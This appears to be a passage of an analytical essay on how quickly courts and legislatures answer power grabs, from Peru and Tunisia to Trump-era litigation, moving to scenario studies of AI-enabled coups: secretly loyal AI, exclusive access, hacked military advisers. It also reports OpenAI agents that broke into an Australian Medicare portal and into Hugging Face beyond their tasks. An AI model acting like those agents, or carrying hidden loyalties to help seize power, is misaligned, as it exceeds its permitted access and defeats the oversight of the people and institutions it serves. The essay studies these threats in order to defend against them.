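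The government moved fast both times, and judges acted within about a day. But in the April case, the people were still on the ground when the order came. Their lawyers knew from March what to expect, and the Supreme Court had just told the government to give notice. An attacker who repeats a fast move gives opponents time to prepare, even if they could not stop it the first time.

### Two agencies that closed while the cases went on

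The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) employed more than 10,000 people and managed most American foreign aid. Trump froze that aid on 20 January 2025. Within two weeks, officials had sent senior staff home and shut the headquarters. Musk boasted of feeding the agency "into the wood chipper". On 7 February a judge temporarily stopped the government from putting another 2,200 employees on leave. Two weeks later he let the government proceed, concluding that the employees had not shown irreparable harm.

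Other challengers had more success in court. Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to pay aid groups for work they had already completed, and on 5 March the Supreme Court let that order stand by five votes to four. But the government was cancelling the programmes themselves, and five days later it announced that it had ended 83% of them. On 18 March a judge in Maryland found that Musk and DOGE had probably violated the Constitution in dismantling USAID, but an appeals court suspended his order ten days later. USAID stopped operating on 1 July, and the State Department took over what remained.

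Judges understood within weeks what was happening to USAID, so confusion does not explain their failure to save it. Their orders were partial, some did not last, and the administration dismantled the agency quickly. Congress had established USAID by law as an independent agency in 1998 and could have demanded its restoration, but the president's party controlled both houses. By the time a court could have settled who had the power to close the agency, clinics abroad had shut and experienced staff had left. All Rise News' *Trump's First 100 Days* is otherwise enthusiastic about the courts but concedes that it is unclear how much of the damage to agencies judges can repair.

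The United States Institute of Peace, a much smaller body that Congress founded to study and mediate conflicts, obtained a full judgment but still lost. Trump dismissed most of its board in March 2025. On 17 March, DOGE staff entered its headquarters with help from the Washington police. Two days later, Judge Beryl Howell refused to issue an emergency order, although she sharply criticised the DOGE staff's conduct. The new leaders then dismissed nearly all the institute's staff and transferred the building to another government agency.

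On 19 May, 63 days after the takeover, Howell ruled that removing the board was unlawful and that everything the new leaders had done was void. Staff returned to the building within days. On 27 June an appeals court suspended her ruling while the government appealed. The administration took control again, repeated the dismissals, and in December put Trump's name on the building.

Howell's ruling removed the legal basis for both the dismissals and the transfer, as expected under the doctrine of nullity. It lasted 39 days. The government had better prospects than an ordinary plotter because it had a serious claim that a president may dismiss such officials, and higher courts were willing to hear it. However, the speed of the original takeover made little difference to the institute's staff, because the administration could retake the building at any pace once the appeals court had ruled.

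### The limit on universal injunctions

On the first day of his second term, Trump signed an order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. A judge in Seattle blocked it three days later. On 27 June 2025, in a dispute over the order, the Supreme Court limited universal, or nationwide, injunctions.

The limit could have forced families to sue one by one, but a class action lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. On 10 July, 13 days after the Supreme Court's decision, a judge in New Hampshire recognised a nationwide class of affected children and protected them all from the citizenship order. SCOTUSblog later noted that the lower courts had uniformly blocked the order before it came back to the Supreme Court.

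The challengers adapted quickly because the children all had the same claim. A class action is harder to bring for people whose circumstances differ, such as employees dismissed from different departments for different reasons. The June decision is most likely to recreate the backlog of individual cases for these people.

### The tariffs and the refunds

The tariff litigation took much longer and reversed much more. In early 2025, Trump used a 1977 emergency law to tax imports. Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) explains that the tariffs included the "reciprocal" ones of April 2025, which covered most countries, and others he linked to migration and fentanyl. A trade court ruled against them on 28 May, 56 days after he announced the reciprocal tariffs, but an appeals court let the government keep collecting them. The Supreme Court heard the case in November and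 ruled six to three on 20 February 2026 that the emergency law did not authorise tariffs.

The challengers waited 324 days after the April announcement for a ruling. That single ruling struck down every tariff based on that law, regardless of how many shipments the government had taxed in the meantime.

Trump ended the old tariffs on the day of the ruling and, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, imposed replacements under another law within hours. This comes close to acting inside an opponent's decision cycle, because the situation changed as soon as the court had ruled. But the replacement law is much weaker, since it caps the tariff at 15% and lets it last only 150 days unless Congress extends it. Each time a court rejects one legal basis, the government may have to rely on a narrower one.

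In March the trade court ruled that everyone who had paid the tariffs was entitled to a refund, and refunds began after that. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds* that the government owed $166 billion to more than 330,000 importers. By August it had returned over $115 billion, or about 69%. Thousands of importers were still waiting, many of them small businesses that lacked lawyers or had run into technical errors in the claims system.

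The administration argued that only importers who had sued should receive refunds. The trade court certified a class action in October, and in November the lawyers for the class asked it to order automatic payment to everyone. The government had until 9 December to reply, so the dispute was still open in early December 2026.

Money is easier to return than a lost job or four months in prison, and the government must add interest. But a refund comes too late for a shop that has already closed. Refunds also go to importers, and CBS News' *How consumers can get a refund for Trump tariffs struck down* reports that only some of the money is reaching customers who paid higher prices.

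### What separated the outcomes

The speed of a leader's first move is a poor guide to whether he succeeded in these cases. Castillo tried to do everything in one speech and had lost by mid-afternoon. Saied won even though he took a year to get his new constitution approved. But speed may be a sign of weakness. Castillo may have felt that he could not wait for the army because he faced a vote on his removal that day. Saied could take his time because he had soldiers at the gates from the first night. The comparison therefore does not prove that haste defeated Castillo or that patience helped Saied.

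Control of the armed forces fits the outcomes of the three attempts to shut a legislature by emergency powers, since soldiers obeyed Fujimori and Saied but refused Castillo. Public support fits less well. Fujimori and Saied were both popular when they acted, but Castillo's Congress was even less popular than he was, and it still removed him after the army refused to act against it.

In Britain and the United States, much depended on whether the government would obey a court, and armies did not decide the outcome. Johnson obeyed at once. The American record is mixed. Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley (2026), in *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)*, examined cases that gave judges reason to stop assuming that officials act properly. EconoTimes reports that they found 60 cases involving breaches of court orders and 112 in which judges distrusted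 what the government told them. Sixty is a serious number, though a small share of about 1,000 lawsuits, and the administration has complied with major defeats, including the tariff ruling.

Speed mattered most where the harm was hard to reverse. A difference of an hour determined which Venezuelans went to prison in El Salvador, and the administration needed only a few weeks to break up most of USAID. In the tariff case, the government still owed the money after a delay of more than ten months. But higher courts mattered as much as speed. If the orders protecting USAID and the Institute of Peace had taken effect early and stayed in force, the administration would have gained much less by moving quickly.

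Speed also does little for a government that needs someone else to act. In October 2026, the administration gave California 48 hours to separate more than 20,000 registered voters whom it accused of not being citizens, then sued the state, according to Progressive State Leaders Committee's *Cases*. The committee is a campaign group that opposes the administration. In what appears to be the same dispute, the Supreme Court refused on election day, 3 November, to stop the state from counting disputed postal ballots, according to thatnoisytrump.com's *Week in Review* (2026). Because American states run their own elections, California could ignore the deadline and keep counting, so the delay worked against the administration.

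The voters in that election also responded late, 21 months after Trump took office. Rogelberg reports that the cost of living, to which the tariffs had contributed, reduced support for Republicans. An election cannot reopen a closed agency by itself, but it can change who controls the budget that would fund a new one.

These cases cannot show how often fast moves or fast responses succeed. They are well known because something dramatic happened, and they leave out leaders who considered seizing power but decided against it, as well as many routine lawsuits. The table records only how long particular institutions took to respond. For the American cases, it counts from the government's action rather than the filing of the lawsuit.

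| Move | First effective answer | Later result | What nobody could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru: dissolution of Congress, 7 December 2022 | About 2 hours | President removed and later imprisoned | Little from the decree itself |
| UK: suspension of Parliament, 10 September 2019 | 14 days | Suspension void | Two weeks of sittings |
| Tunisia: suspension of parliament, 25 July 2021 | None | New constitution after a year | The old parliament and many judges' careers |
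| US: deportation flights, 15 March 2025 | None in time for those on the planes | Release to Venezuela after 4 months | Time in prison |
| US: planned deportations from Texas, 18 April 2025 | Within a day | Order extended on 16 May 2025 | Little |
| US: foreign aid freeze and closure of USAID, from 20 January 2025 | 18 days, partial and temporary | Agency closed on 1 July 2025 | Most programmes and jobs |
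| US: takeover of the Institute of Peace, 17 March 2025 | 63 days | Judgment suspended after 39 days | Interrupted work and lost staff |
| US: "reciprocal" tariffs, 2 April 2025 | 324 days | About 69% of the money refunded by August 2026 | Lost business and some higher prices |

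## Scenario studies of AI-enabled coups: how much depends on speed

In Peru and Tunisia, presidents could close parliament only if soldiers obeyed them. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues asked what would happen if machines could replace those soldiers. They concluded that a small group, or even one person, could then seize power in an established democracy. They assumed AI far more capable than any that existed at the time, able to outdo the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design, and to control robots that could fight. Nobody has carried out such a coup, so they relied on reasoning, forecasts and invented scenarios.

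### Loyal machines, secret loyalties and exclusive access

Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials who might refuse him. Davidson and colleagues worry that a leader could replace these people with AI that obeys only him, which they call singular loyalty. He would not need to be planning a coup when he replaced them. In one of their scenarios, an army buys robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. If the head of state later gives an unlawful order, some of the robots will obey it.

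An AI has a secret loyalty if someone has trained it to serve them while appearing to serve everyone else. The head of an AI company might use AI to do the technical work, so that no employee knew. Each generation of AI could then build the same loyalty into the next, until one controlled an army's drones. Auditors might find the loyalty if they had good access. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, teams that could study a model's training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not.

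The third danger is exclusive access, in which a few people can use much stronger AI than everyone else. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. A chief executive could demand an unrestricted version to save time, and a president could demand one on grounds of national security. Either could use it to plan a seizure of power, or to hide an AI's loyalty to them so well that outsiders with weaker AI could not detect it.

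Davidson told AXRP that a coup might need only 10% of the machines to be secretly loyal, if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Coups by a few dozen soldiers have succeeded in the same way.

### Thirty days of thinking in one

Davidson and colleagues also expect such AI to think much faster than people do. They compare a machine that works all day with a person who works eight hours:

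days of human thinking per day = speed-up × (24 ÷ 8)

An AI that thinks 10 times faster than a person would do 30 eight-hour workdays of human thinking in 24 hours, and one that thinks 100 times faster would do 300. Peru's Congress took two hours to remove Castillo. In that time, the faster AI could have done 25 workdays of thinking about how to stop the vote, but it could not have brought soldiers to the building any sooner.

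There could also be many of these machines. Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that the largest AI company will be able to run about 10^23 calculations per second by 2030. Nobody knows how much computation a human brain does, and estimates range from 10^13 to 10^17 calculations per second. If AI needed as much computing power as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies at human speed.

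The same computers could run fewer copies at a higher speed, so speed and numbers are partly interchangeable. In a day, 300 copies working at human speed for eight hours would do as much as one copy working 100 times faster around the clock. The 300 copies would be just as good for writing 300 dismissal letters, but much worse for a plan in which each step depends on the result of the last, because most of them would have to wait.

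In an interview recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, who wrote that year's study with Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, told Zershaaneh Qureshi that checks and balances had "evolved over many centuries to work at human speeds" and might not carry over to the speeds and abilities of AI. For example, a hearing schedule that is adequate for supervising people could be almost useless for supervising AI. If a parliamentary committee questioned the head of a government AI project every 90 days, one AI running at 100 times human speed could do 27,000 working days of human thinking between hearings, or more than a century of one person's work.

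But Hadshar gave several other reasons why people might fail to stop a small group from gaining power, and none of them requires the group to act quickly. People might not notice, they might be preoccupied with a war or unemployment, or the group might make them rich enough not to object. She also thinks elections could continue while a few people made the decisions that mattered.

### If the machines worked at a human pace

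One can test how much the argument depends on speed by imagining AI that can do a soldier's or an official's job but thinks no faster than a person and works no longer hours.

A robot that obeys only the president is just as dangerous at this pace. If he has spent five years replacing the guards at parliament with such robots, he can close it whenever he likes and take a year over the rest, as Saied did. A secret loyalty also remains a threat, since it depends on nobody finding it. Even exclusive access is still somewhat useful, because better advice is an advantage even when it arrives a few days later.

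A president with enough AI systems could also seize power slowly. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a government could audit every opposition donor's taxes and prosecute each small error. It could do this over several years and stay within the law in every individual case.

Of the paths to a coup, a secret military build-up depends most on speed. In one scenario, a company automates its research and then its factories. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive orders his robots to make an army of small drones. This works only if he finishes before the government can stop him. At a human pace, designing the drones and equipping the factories would take years, and officials would have much more time to notice.

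### If soldiers and officials were still people

Suppose AI is as fast as Davidson and colleagues expect, but people still do all the work of soldiers and officials. A president could get the best legal pretext for each decree in seconds, but he would still need army officers to obey him.

In one scenario in the study by Davidson and colleagues, a few plotters stage a coup without robots by hacking the AI adviser that most of an army's officers rely on. They have it tell every officer at once that the coup has broad support and is already over. In the earlier example of the coordination game, an officer joined only if he thought the coup had a better than 80% chance of success, and advice from a source he trusted might persuade him that it did. Speed helps the plotters, because officers who heard the news over a week would have time to call each other. But the plotters gain more from the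 officers' reliance on one adviser. If officers used five different systems and four reported that nothing had happened, the message would be much less convincing.

Fast advice leaves the plotters dependent on the people they are outrunning, so it does not meet the fourth of the five conditions for collapse. Replacing those people does. Suppose that a seizure fails unless 20 people obey, and that each independently has an 80% chance of obeying. The chance that all of them do is

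0.8^20 ≈ 0.01

If the plotters move so fast that people have less time to doubt them, and each person's chance of obeying rises to 90%, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12%. If the plotters instead replace 15 of the 20 with machines that always obey, only five people can refuse, and the chance is 0.8^5, or about 33%. If they replace all 20, nobody is left to refuse. These numbers are invented, and real officials watch what their colleagues do, but replacement still reduces the number of people who can refuse, whereas speed may make each person less likely to refuse.

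Machines can also make a coup harder. If the 15 machines are copies of one system, and there is a 50% chance that it refuses unlawful orders, the plotters' chance of success falls from 33% to about 16%. If it always refuses, they have no chance. An army of law-abiding robots might therefore be safer than an army of people. The result depends on whom the machines obey, and engineers, officials and legislators would mostly decide that years before a coup.

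Replacing people with machines also matters after the initial seizure of power. Davidson told AXRP about a military government in Ghana that handed power to a more democratic one because many parts of society were dissatisfied with how it ran the country. The soldiers had weapons, but they could not run the country without other people's help. A ruler with enough capable machines would not need that help, and a general strike like the one that defeated Wolfgang Kapp would not stop the state from working.

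Davidson and colleagues did not run this test, so the entries in the table are inferences from how they describe each path.

| Path to power | If AI works at a human pace | If soldiers and officials are people |
|---|---|---|
| Robots that openly obey one leader | Still works | Not available |
| Robots with a secret loyalty | Still works | Not available |
| Hacking an army's robots | Harder, because defenders have time to respond | Not available |
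| Secretly building a robot force | Much harder | Not available |
| An ordinary coup with AI advice | Loses some surprise | Possible if enough soldiers cooperate |
| A president's gradual removal of checks | Still works | Possible if enough officials cooperate |

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares AI systems under both kinds of government, also suggests that speed is not the main danger. It identifies features that help governments control people, including centralised data, gaps in oversight and overreliance on automation. These features appeared in both democracies and autocracies, and they did not necessarily involve accurate or advanced AI. The paper covers systems already in use by governments rather than attempts to seize power, so it cannot show how much a coup would gain from faster machines.

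### Preparation compressed into days

Speed could still help plotters in ways the table does not capture. They are vulnerable while they prepare, and AI might shorten that period. Davidson and colleagues observe that building a military force has always taken many people a long time, which makes it almost impossible to hide. They expect that a single AI project could one day do more intellectual work on weapons in months than the rest of the world does in ten years.

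Suppose plotters need 60 days to plan a coup and face a 5% chance of discovery each day. Their chance of finishing undiscovered is 0.95^60, or about 5%. An AI that does 30 days of human thinking in a day would finish the planning in two days, which would raise that chance to 0.95^2, or about 90%.

This is a large advantage, but the example assumes that the risk of discovery depends on how long the plotters take. If the risk comes from what they do, acting faster does not reduce it. Sixty suspicious purchases, each with a 5% chance of alerting someone, are as likely to give them away in two days as in 60, and so many orders at once might look stranger. Approaching officers carries the same kind of risk, because any of them may report the conversation.

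Replacing people with AI may protect a coup plot's secrecy better than speed does. If AI does the planning, the plotters need fewer accomplices, so fewer people can reveal the plot. Factories are harder to hide because they need land, power and materials. Production also takes time: even if AI could design a drone in a minute, the drone couldn't be built until its parts were available.

### Harm before anyone notices

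AI could also do its damage before an institution knows that anything has happened. A 2026 case unrelated to coups shows how long an institution can take to notice. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) broke into a government portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its task was to research medical spending, and it retrieved both public and non-public data.

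Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to parliament to date each stage of the response. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. The company emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address for public tip-offs, and nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

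The damage was small. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the data consisted of aggregated statistics and that the agent had not accessed any individual's medical records. He still called the delay in reporting the breach utterly unacceptable. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have responded better. Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) reported that the company admitted it should have told the government sooner.

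The agent's speed explains very little of this delay. If the agent had taken a week to get in instead of a few hours, OpenAI would probably still have found out weeks later, because it was relying on a review of past runs. After recording the breach, OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia. Better monitoring could have revealed the breach sooner, and a rule requiring prompt notice could have made OpenAI tell Australia sooner.

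Something similar happened when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said the attack lasted days and OpenAI did not notice it until well after the threat was under control and the FBI knew about it. A state that relies on AI companies to report what their systems do may therefore learn of an attack later than one that also monitors its own networks.

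A coup could not stay secret for 83 days, because a new ruler has to tell people to obey him. But plotters could use the months beforehand to copy files, gain access to payment systems or tamper with the software that controls an army's drones. This preparation depends more on staying hidden than on being fast. A human spy working slowly in an unwatched system would have the same advantage.

### A lead that grows while institutions deliberate

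Speed matters more if the attacker keeps getting stronger while a court or legislature decides what to do. Davidson and colleagues think this could happen once AI can do all the work of improving AI. They cite Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, within four months of that point, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates. They compare that much progress to the difference between GPT-2, an early language model, and ChatGPT.

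Three years' progress in four months is nine times the normal pace. If outside auditors get each model after a delay, then

auditors' lag in normal progress = delay × pace

If AI progress runs at nine times its normal pace, a four-month delay leaves the auditors three years of normal progress behind, and they may be unable to detect a secret loyalty hidden in the newest model. A competitor that cannot automate its own research would fall behind by eight months of normal progress every month.

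Legal action against the company could be far slower. Davidson and colleagues note that complex antitrust cases often take many years and new legislation can also take years. The company could use its money and influence to cause more delay, because blocking a political decision is often much easier than getting one made. By the time the government wins, the company may be able to defeat any attempt to enforce the judgment.

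This scenario comes closest to meeting the condition that late answers are worthless. In the tariff case, the Supreme Court could still restore the money after 324 days because the government had not become any harder to overrule. A court that took 324 days to rule on an AI project might face a much stronger opponent than it did at the start.

An interim order could help if it froze the project while the court considered the case. The company's lead would then stop growing, provided that the company obeyed and inspectors could check. Inspectors may find a secret training run hard to recognise, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever it is computing.

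The 40% estimate is also one researcher's forecast, and it means Davidson thought such a jump was less likely than not. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives some evidence that full automation had not arrived by November 2026. The three researchers had tested whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. The researchers described these as first results and planned to repeat the tests with better models. A lead in software also does not provide an army, although it could give a small group a dangerous advantage in hacking.

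### What defenders could do with the same tools

Courts, legislatures and government agencies can use AI too. Detection is the most obvious use, because a program can watch a network all night and read messages as soon as they arrive. In July 2026, before it was known that an agent had entered the Medicare portal, Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, ASD (2026), advised organisations that use AI agents to monitor them continuously, keep thorough logs and give them more autonomy only as confidence in them grows. This is sensible advice, but ASD did not report how well these precautions had worked.

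AI could also make it easier to go to court. If lawyers take three days to draft a challenge and a judge takes two days to rule, instant drafting would cut the reaction lag from five days to two. AI might help most where a ruling protects only the people who sue. If only ten of 1,000 unlawfully dismissed people had sued, software could draft complaints for the other 990 in an afternoon. But judges would then have 990 more cases to decide, and the government could use the same software to draft its replies.

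Legislators could ask AI to search a long bill for a clause that gives the president too much power, or to draft an alternative before the vote, but they would still need a majority. Faster drafting would not have helped the Tunisian parliament when soldiers kept its members out.

Institutions can also prepare automatic holds. Under such a rule, a mass dismissal or a transfer of control over a payment system would not take effect for a fixed period, perhaps seven days. A plotter whose AI works 100 times faster than a person would still have to wait seven days. The hold protects the institution if

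length of hold > time to notice + time to obtain a court order

A seven-day hold is long enough if officials notice the move within a day and a judge rules in three days, but far too short if officials need 83 days to notice. The hold would need an exception for real emergencies, which a plotter would try to use, and it would be worthless if he could switch it off. A central bank could require approval from two officials who do not answer to the same person.

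AI that refuses unlawful orders would respond faster than any of these defences because it could match the attacker's pace. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI to follow the law, buying military AI from several independent suppliers and making sure that no single person controls enough of it to stage a coup. They admit that the rules are hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, each side may give the AI a plausible legal argument, and someone could lie to it about what has happened. Companies can catch repeated misuse by reviewing logs later, but a single wrong decision might be enough for an army to lose the capital.

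Hadshar wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have access to the best AI, so that the executive is not the only branch with it. In her interview with Qureshi, she also warned that defensive tools can help attackers. A program that helps citizens organise may also help plotters. Audits for secret loyalties might stop a company from staging a coup, but could also prevent it from disabling its systems if a president misused them. If every court and newspaper relied on the same model, a plotter who controlled it could mislead them all.

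### Whether people and organisations set the pace

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They do not discuss coups, but their reasoning applies to an army that wants to replace its soldiers with robots. The army has to test the robots, buy them, write rules for them and persuade officers to trust them. If this takes ten years, a president will still need people to obey him for most of that time.

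This is a better answer to the danger of replacement than to the danger of exclusive access. Replacing soldiers means changing a large organisation, but a handful of people can start using a new model the day it is ready, without waiting for the rest of society to adopt it. Davidson and colleagues also think that a war, or the fear of one, could push an army into buying robots before testing them properly.

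Slow organisational change can also hold back the defenders. Kapoor and colleagues regard institutions as an important source of stability but say that they need serious reform, which is itself organisational change. A parliament that takes four years to pass a law on military robots will be in time if the army takes ten years to introduce them, but too late if a crisis cuts those ten years to two.
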